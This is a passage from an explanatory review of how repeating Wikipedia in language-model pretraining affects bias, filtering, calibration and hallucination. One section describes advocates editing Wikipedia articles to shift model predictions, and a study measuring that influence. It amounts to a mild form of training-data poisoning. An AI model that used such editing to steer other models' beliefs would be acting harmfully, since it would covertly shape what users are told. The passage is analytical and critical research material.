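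This is limited evidence of inheritance. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model's answers would probably correlate almost as well with a dataset it had never seen. The researchers also didn't measure Wikipedia separately or change its weight. Their results are consistent with models picking up the political leanings of their training text, but we can't tell from them what a few more passes over an encyclopedia would do.

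### Filters that take reference text as their standard

A developer can also pass on an encyclopedia's biases without repeating its articles, by selecting web pages that resemble it for the training data. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, a classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

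Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. With other factors held constant, doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a college degree. These effects were modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

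The filter also didn't measure accuracy. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. A developer who used this filter to select encyclopedia-like text would get more text with an encyclopedia's tone and subjects, but without its fact-checking.

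Newer audits show that such filters don't always disadvantage less-represented groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the percentage of mentions of each group that several filters removed from web text. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
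| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Wikipedia filter removed more mentions of men than of women, raising women's share of the remaining mentions from 21.5% to about 22.1%. The list of obscene words lowered that share, partly because it removed pages about pornographic actresses. The Wikipedia filter did little to remove harmful text, keeping about nine tenths of the sentences that other filters had flagged.

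Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to remove it than to remove mainstream white English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, whereas the school newspaper results might lead one to expect the opposite. The two studies measured different things, and filters that share a reference text can still compare it with different texts.

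Strict filtering for educational value seems to leave very little of this language. Deas and colleagues identified it in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, a web collection filtered this way, and in 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. These counts are rough, because even among texts that their classifier labelled with over 90% confidence, native speakers found features of the language in only 23%.

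Part of the loss may come from the subjects and formats that a filter selects. Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu filter increases the share of science, history, health and politics, along with academic writing and explanatory articles. The filter that selects text resembling GPT-4 conversations keeps more entertainment, games, comment sections and creative writing. Either shift can happen without the filter selecting for who wrote the text, but people differ in the subjects they write about and the language they use.

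When Longpre and colleagues kept web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites, their models did better on most question-answering tests but produced more toxic text. Filtering for reference-like text therefore doesn't reproduce Wikipedia's effect on toxicity. Books may partly explain the increase in toxicity, since they score high on quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. But removing the highest-quality pages also made the output more toxic, so this explanation is incomplete.

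### Editing Wikipedia to influence models

If models pick up an encyclopedia's slant, people might edit the encyclopedia to influence them. The volunteer group Pro-Animal Wikipedians has added 125 factual passages about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and institutions. In 2026, researchers tested how these edits affect small models. They set out to show that editing Wikipedia could be a cost-effective strategy for advocates, so they had an interest in a positive result.

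They fine-tuned one Llama model with a billion parameters on 118 of the edited sections and another on 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Model | Animal-welfare text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on unrelated passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

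Each model got better at predicting the kind of text it had trained on. But the test used the training passages, so the models may only have memorized the passages' wording.

The researchers also trained the model on all 236 texts together and estimated how much each one affected its predictions on 170 questions. For the 80 questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential texts were all edits, in each of five training orders. For the 90 other questions about the same organizations, about half were edits, as expected by chance.

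A third test used a better control, comparing 36 edits with other sections of the same articles. The researchers measured how similarly training on each section and training on each question would change an 8-billion-parameter model. Across the questions about animal welfare, edits made up 68% of the five closest matches, compared with about half for other questions.

These results show, unsurprisingly, that text about animal welfare affects predictions about animal welfare. The researchers didn't test whether a model would answer a user differently or show more concern for animals. The edits made up all or half of the fine-tuning text, a far larger share than they would in pretraining. If each section had 1,000 tokens, 118 sections repeated six times would make up about one in every 14 million tokens of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run.

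The researchers argue that upsampling and news coverage of the same facts would offset much of this dilution. But Wikipedia's version adds less the more a fact is covered elsewhere, so the edits should matter most for facts that few other sources cover.

### What later training can change

Later training can change a model's answers without removing the effects of pretraining. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models before most of the tests, and differences from the pretraining data remained. They measured this most clearly with the age of the data. Scores fell by an average of 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test, and by 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test, even when the fine-tuning data came from the right period. Fine-tuning had the larger effect in these small models.

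Training on example answers after pretraining can also make a slant stronger. Olmo 3's data for this stage had fewer political documents than its pretraining data, but a much higher ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning ones. On five of the eight issues, it also had significantly stronger positions than the pretraining datasets. The models' positions pointed the same way before and after this training. A developer who finds a slant in a finished assistant therefore can't assume that it came from an encyclopedia, or from pretraining alone.

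Gaps in coverage are harder to fix at this stage. A developer can train an assistant to name as many women as men when a user asks for a list of chemists, but the assistant can only name women it has learned about. The developer could instead repeat articles about women more often during pretraining. If 20% of an encyclopedia's biographies are about women and all the biographies are equally long, four passes over the women's biographies and one over the men's would give both the same amount of text. The training data would still cover four times as many men as women.

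## What repetition does to calibration

A model that has learned an encyclopedia's facts and errors can still be more or less confident in them than it should be. Extra passes over the text probably change that confidence. Researchers use "calibration" for two different properties, and whether extra passes improve it depends partly on which one they mean.

### Confidence in answers and frequency of statements

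Answer calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers usually measure it by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The result is the expected calibration error. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the error is 0.20.

Distribution calibration concerns the text a model generates when it hasn't been asked a specific question. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines it for whole statements, since the same fact can be worded in many ways. Statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average frequency of the statements in accurate text. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would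 have to move for the model's probabilities to match those averages.

Suppose every text gives a date for one of two bridges, and each bridge has one right date and one plausible wrong date. The table shows how often each statement appears in accurate text and in the output of two models.

| Statement | Accurate text | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge A, right date | 80% | 40% | 20% |
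| Bridge A, wrong date | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bridge B, right date | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Bridge B, wrong date | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Model X has a calibrated distribution. It gives two statements a probability of 40% each, and their average frequency in accurate text is also 40%. But 40% of what it writes is false, and when a user asks for the date of bridge B, it favours the wrong date with 67% confidence. Its average confidence across the two bridges is 83%, but only one of its two answers is right.

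Model Y's answers are calibrated, because it gives the right date for either bridge with 100% confidence and never writes a wrong one. But accurate text mentions bridge A four times as often as bridge B, and the model reverses that ratio, so its miscalibration is 60%. Repeating the text about bridge B 16 times would produce these proportions. Upsampling can therefore make the distribution less calibrated without making any answer less reliable.

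### Matching the mixture

Pretraining tends to calibrate a model to its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose the statements a model gives a high probability make up 60% of its output but 70% of the training data. Scaling up their probabilities by a common factor and shrinking the rest to compensate would lower the loss, so training that reaches a minimum should already have made this correction. Consistent with this, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that the calibration error of token predictions fell during pretraining on artificial grammars, whether or not the training documents carried descriptive labels.

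The argument applies to whatever mixture the developer has chosen, even one that doesn't match the world. If the encyclopedia is repeated r times and k web pages disagree with it, a model that fits the mixture perfectly gives the encyclopedia's answer a probability of r/(r + k), which rises with each pass. That confidence is right only if it equals the fraction of such disputes in which the encyclopedia is correct. If the encyclopedia is correct in 75% of its disputes with three web pages, nine passes produce the right confidence. Four passes leave it 18 points too low, and 20 make it 12 points too high.

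When a fact appears only in the encyclopedia, no other text limits the model's confidence in it. Suppose the encyclopedia is right about 95% of such facts, and a model that has partly learned them gives its answers a probability of 60%. The model is underconfident, so more passes over the encyclopedia improve its calibration until its confidence reaches 95%, and further passes make its calibration worse. The loss still falls as confidence rises from 95% to 99%, which looks like progress to a developer, because the loss measures agreement with the encyclopedia.

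### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala proved that calibration of the distribution has a cost. Their bound depends on the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training statements. Leaving out small corrections,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration

Suppose 1,000 training texts each state one true fact, and 250 of them state a fact that no other text does. The monofact rate is then 25%. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 25% of further texts from the same source would state facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model therefore has to give roughly 25% probability to statements it hasn't seen. But if the facts are arbitrary, like a village's population, nothing in the training data reveals which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true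 ones. Nearly all of the 25% therefore goes to false statements. If the model is miscalibrated by 10 percentage points, the minimum probability of false statements falls to about 15%.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms lower this minimum by only about two percentage points.

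The bound is only a minimum, and a calibrated model can hallucinate far more often. For example, a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a perfectly calibrated distribution, but almost everything it writes is false. Kalai and Vempala also described a nearly calibrated method whose hallucination rate doesn't exceed the monofact rate, so the minimum can't be much higher in general. The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that only repeats its training texts never hallucinates. But its distribution is badly calibrated whenever many facts are missing from those texts.

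Repeating an encyclopedia doesn't avoid the bound. The theory assumes that the training texts are independent samples. If a developer copied every text once, no fact would appear exactly once, but the model would learn nothing about the facts missing from the data. The bound therefore depends on the monofact rate before copying. Uneven copying changes the miscalibration by moving probability toward the repeated texts. This lowers the minimum hallucination rate, but the actual rate could still go up or down.

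Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that, under similar assumptions, a model will very probably hallucinate if it gives probability to statements absent from its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. Collecting more data doesn't by itself prevent this. Repetition can therefore reduce this kind of hallucination only if it moves probability from unseen statements to seen ones.

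In this theory, however, a fact is any statement that the source contains. As Das and Srivastava point out, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it states something that isn't in Wikipedia. Repeating a Wikipedia hoax doesn't count as hallucinating, so a developer could lower the measured hallucination rate by making the model reproduce Wikipedia's errors more accurately.

### Repeating one example in twenty

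Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether deliberate repetition reduces hallucination. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a list from the one before it. Each list gave a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

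They then counted some of the training lists twice. With 5,000 lists, doubling the weight of 312 of them could halve the hallucination rate, although it increased miscalibration. Doubling the weight of every list had no effect, since the proportions stayed the same. If this carries over to language models, repeating an encyclopedia matters only to the extent that the developer repeats it more than other text.

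In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 biographies of invented people, written from templates. Each biography included a name and six details, such as a hometown and an employer. The researchers measured hallucination as the share of false statements in biographies that the models wrote freely. Separately, they gave the models the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether the models completed it correctly.

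In the best-known experiment, researchers trained T5-Small normally for two thirds of the run, on data with a monofact rate of 28%, and then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Sentence-completion errors fell slightly and then levelled off. Without the repetition, these errors kept falling slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed higher.

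The timing had opposite effects on the two kinds of model. T5 models have a separate component that processes the whole input in both directions, while GPT-2 models, like most current language models, process text only from left to right.

| Models | Repetition at the start | Repetition at the end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little effect on hallucination | Less hallucination | Little effect |
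| GPT-2 Medium and Large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little effect |

Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident in the repeated examples, which shifts probability away from the uncertain statements where most hallucinations occur. This fits the T5 results but doesn't explain why late repetition had the opposite effect in GPT-2. They propose, but haven't tested, that the two model designs respond differently to the change in frequencies.

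A model could also hallucinate less by writing about the repeated people more often, much as Model Y writes mostly about bridge B. The researchers warn of this side effect, which would explain why T5-Small hallucinated less without getting much better at completing sentences. A lower hallucination rate achieved this way is useful when the model chooses the subject, but not when a user asks about someone whose biography the developer didn't repeat.

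A later study, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit in the simplest setting. It rebuilt the bigram experiment with invented statements about who ate what and where, designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements as true, and trained on a sample of 200. Adding ten copies of chosen statements reduced hallucination modestly, and more repetition didn't always reduce it further.

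Adding random noise to the model's counts, as privacy methods do to hide the influence of individual examples, made hallucination steadily worse. Noise and repetition both make a model less calibrated. Miscalibration helps when it concentrates probability on true statements the model has seen, and does harm when it spreads probability to statements it hasn't.

### What this means for the end of pretraining

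Many developers upsample their curated text near the end of pretraining. Their models mostly resemble GPT-2, in which late repetition increased hallucination, so the T5 result is weak support for this practice. If architecture explains the difference between the two results, these developers should repeat an encyclopedia early instead.

The experiment differs greatly from pretraining, though. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times makes them about 34% of the training text, while English Wikipedia made up 0.32% of the final phase planned for Soofi S, roughly a hundredth as much. The test models were also small and trained repeatedly on the same few thousand biographies, which all had the same structure. A late phase of pretraining usually changes the learning rate and the other sources too, and either change could matter more than one extra pass over Wikipedia.

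Miao and Kearns repeated examples chosen at random, but they expect that repeating only the facts that appear once would work better, because a model is already confident in the frequent ones. Another pass over an encyclopedia repeats both kinds, such as the population of a village and the height of a famous mountain. Nobody has tested whether repeating only the articles with rare facts would make a model invent fewer facts than repeating the whole encyclopedia does.

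### Confidence in popular answers

In fully trained models, confidence depends on familiarity as well as accuracy. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer, and it averaged 0.765 on wrong answers.

In tests with ChatGPT, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named a person or place more popular than the right one. Another common error was to name something that Wikipedia often mentions together with the subject of the question, such as a film's producer instead of its director. For films and songs, the models' confidence in a wrong answer rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned it together with the subject. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66, after allowing for the popularity of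 the subject and the answer. For basketball players they were close to zero, perhaps because Wikipedia rarely mentions a player together with any particular city.

This suggests how repeating a completely accurate article could do harm. Suppose an article names a film's producer five times and its director once. Each pass over the article links the film to the producer five times and to the director only once. A model that hasn't learned what each of them did could become more confident that the producer directed the film. But the study compared facts in finished models whose training data weren't available, so its correlations don't show that extra passes have this effect.

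*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on multiple-choice questions and measured the popularity of each option by Wikipedia page views. As the popularity of the chosen option rose, accuracy fell from 45% to 3%, while confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. Much of the fall in accuracy comes from the test design. In most versions, the researchers made the wrong options more popular than the right one, so a model that chose a very popular option was almost certain to be wrong.

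The effect is much smaller in a fairer comparison, between versions of the same questions. Llama 3 8B got 44.9% right with randomly chosen wrong options, 45.5% with very popular ones, and 44.9% when the right answer was the most popular. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did show an effect, scoring 65.1%, 58.7% and 67.3% in the same three conditions. Popular wrong answers can therefore mislead a model, but these tests don't suggest that models generally choose the most famous option.

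### Common facts crowding out rare ones

A frequent fact can also replace a rarer one in a model's answers even when all the training data are true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The country's name seems to have outweighed the word "singer".

In one experiment, researchers trained models from scratch on pairs of artificial statements that shared most of their words but had different endings. One statement in each pair appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The models sometimes gave the common ending to the rare statement, and each doubling of the frequency ratio raised the rate of this error by about the same amount. The error was also more common when the statements shared more words and when the model was larger.

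Upsampling an encyclopedia could make a model more or less likely to confuse a lesser-known fact with a famous one, depending on where the facts appear. Suppose a town has two bridges. The famous bridge's date appears 100 times in the training data, including three times in the encyclopedia, and the other bridge's date appears only once, also in the encyclopedia. Going from one pass over the encyclopedia to four changes the ratio from 100:1 to 109:4, or about 27:1, so the model should give the famous bridge's date for the other bridge less often. If the lesser-known date appears only on a local website that the developer doesn't repeat, the ratio rises to 109:1, and the extra passes slightly increase the risk of error.

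The finding about model size seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that larger models can learn rarer facts, possibly because the researchers trained each model on a small dataset until it stopped improving, whereas a large pretraining run gives a bigger model far more to learn. The effect of frequency is therefore more likely to hold in pretraining than the effect of size.

### Calibration after many passes

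Few studies have directly measured how calibration changes with more passes over the same data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) come close in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with requested properties and to suggest changes to DNA sequences, using datasets with different monofact rates, and found that repeated training increased calibration error. These are specialized tasks, so the error may not rise in the same way when a developer repeats an encyclopedia within a much larger training run.

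The same study shows that suppressing unseen statements reduces correct new statements as well as false ones. Models trained on data with more monofacts also proposed more formulas that were correct but absent from their training data, although this advantage shrank as repeated training worsened calibration. For village populations, suppressing unseen statements is still worthwhile, since nobody can work out a correct figure by guessing.

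Other evidence is indirect. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), models that repeated a fixed set of web pages had their lowest held-out loss after about 9 to 14 passes and then overfitted. Growing overconfidence would produce this pattern, because the loss heavily penalizes confident errors. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models reduced the late rise in loss, so at least part of the rise came from errors that differed between models. But loss also rises if a model's predictions become less accurate. These models also had no fresh web text between passes.

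Too much repetition may also worsen a model's uncertain predictions. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) trained an existing model for up to 180 passes over mathematical text. Accuracy peaked at around 50 passes and then fell sharply. Further repetition mainly reinforced tokens that the model already predicted well, while its predictions of uncertain tokens got worse. In the sentence about the village's population, the uncertain tokens are the digits, which a developer wants the model to learn.

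A model whose confidence is too high overall can still rank its answers well. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well various scores separated right answers from wrong ones during fine-tuning. Some scores got considerably worse at this from one pass to another. For the average token probability on SQuAD, a reading test, the separation barely changed, from 0.364 after one pass to 0.345 after full training. If a model still ranks its answers well, a developer can correct its overconfidence by lowering all its stated probabilities. But this correction can't separate the encyclopedia's errors from its true statements if the model is equally confident in both.

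### How later training changes confidence

The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant often makes its answers less calibrated. The standard example is OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce. The pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards preferred outputs, so it doesn't push the model toward calibration the way predicting text does.

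Part of the reason may be how developers score models. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a model with a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting uncertainty. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold given to the model. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

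*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that training on example answers can also significantly worsen calibration. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports these average calibration errors on PopQA, the test of obscure and well-known facts used earlier.

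| Measure of confidence | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Estimate of whether the model knows the answer | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The reasoning models were better calibrated by one measure and worse by another. The low error in the last row suggests that models can have usable information about what they know even when their answers sound far too confident. Developers can also train models directly for calibration. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), this training made repeated outputs more varied in 8 of 12 models, but one version of it made 7 models produce fewer valid multiple-choice questions.

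All this makes it hard to see how repeating an encyclopedia in pretraining affects a finished assistant's calibration. A test of extra passes should measure calibration both before and after any later training.

### Invention, true facts and copied errors

Repetition can lead a model to make up fewer answers while raising its confidence in both true facts and the source's errors. Suppose 1,000 facts appear only in an encyclopedia, which gets 95% of them right. A model learns 500 of the encyclopedia's statements at first and 800 after extra passes. It learns the errors as easily as the true statements, and when it hasn't learned an answer, it makes one up that is almost always wrong.

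| Answers | Before the extra passes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 475 | 760 |
| Copied from an error in the encyclopedia | 25 | 40 |
| Invented | 500 | 200 |

False answers fall from 525 to 240 in total, while copied errors rise by 60%. If the model had said "I don't know" whenever it hadn't learned an answer, it would have had no made-up answers to begin with, and the extra passes would have added 285 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

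The evidence that repetition makes a model fabricate less is mixed. Repetition should help when a fact appears often enough for the model to recall it, as in this example. It is doubtful whether repetition also makes a model more cautious about facts it still hasn't learned, because the experiments with invented biographies gave opposite results for different models and mostly measured what the models wrote unprompted.

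The claim that repetition raises a model's confidence in true facts has much better support. Training directly rewards this confidence, and recall improves the more often a fact appears. The gain should be small for facts that are already common on the web. If a fact appears in only one wording, the gain may depend on the prompt including the start of the original sentence.

Confidence in the source's errors should rise for the same reason, since the loss is computed the same way for true and false sentences. The experiments with implanted false facts and consistently wrong mathematics support this, except that models are less likely to adopt claims that conflict with much of what they have learned. That exception shouldn't apply to an error like a wrong date for an obscure bridge, which conflicts with almost nothing. No experiment seems to have measured this for real encyclopedia errors,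 but researchers could do so with Wikipedia's edit history. They could collect false statements that editors corrected after a model's training data ended, then compare how confident two models are in them, one trained on the uncorrected articles for one pass and the other for six.
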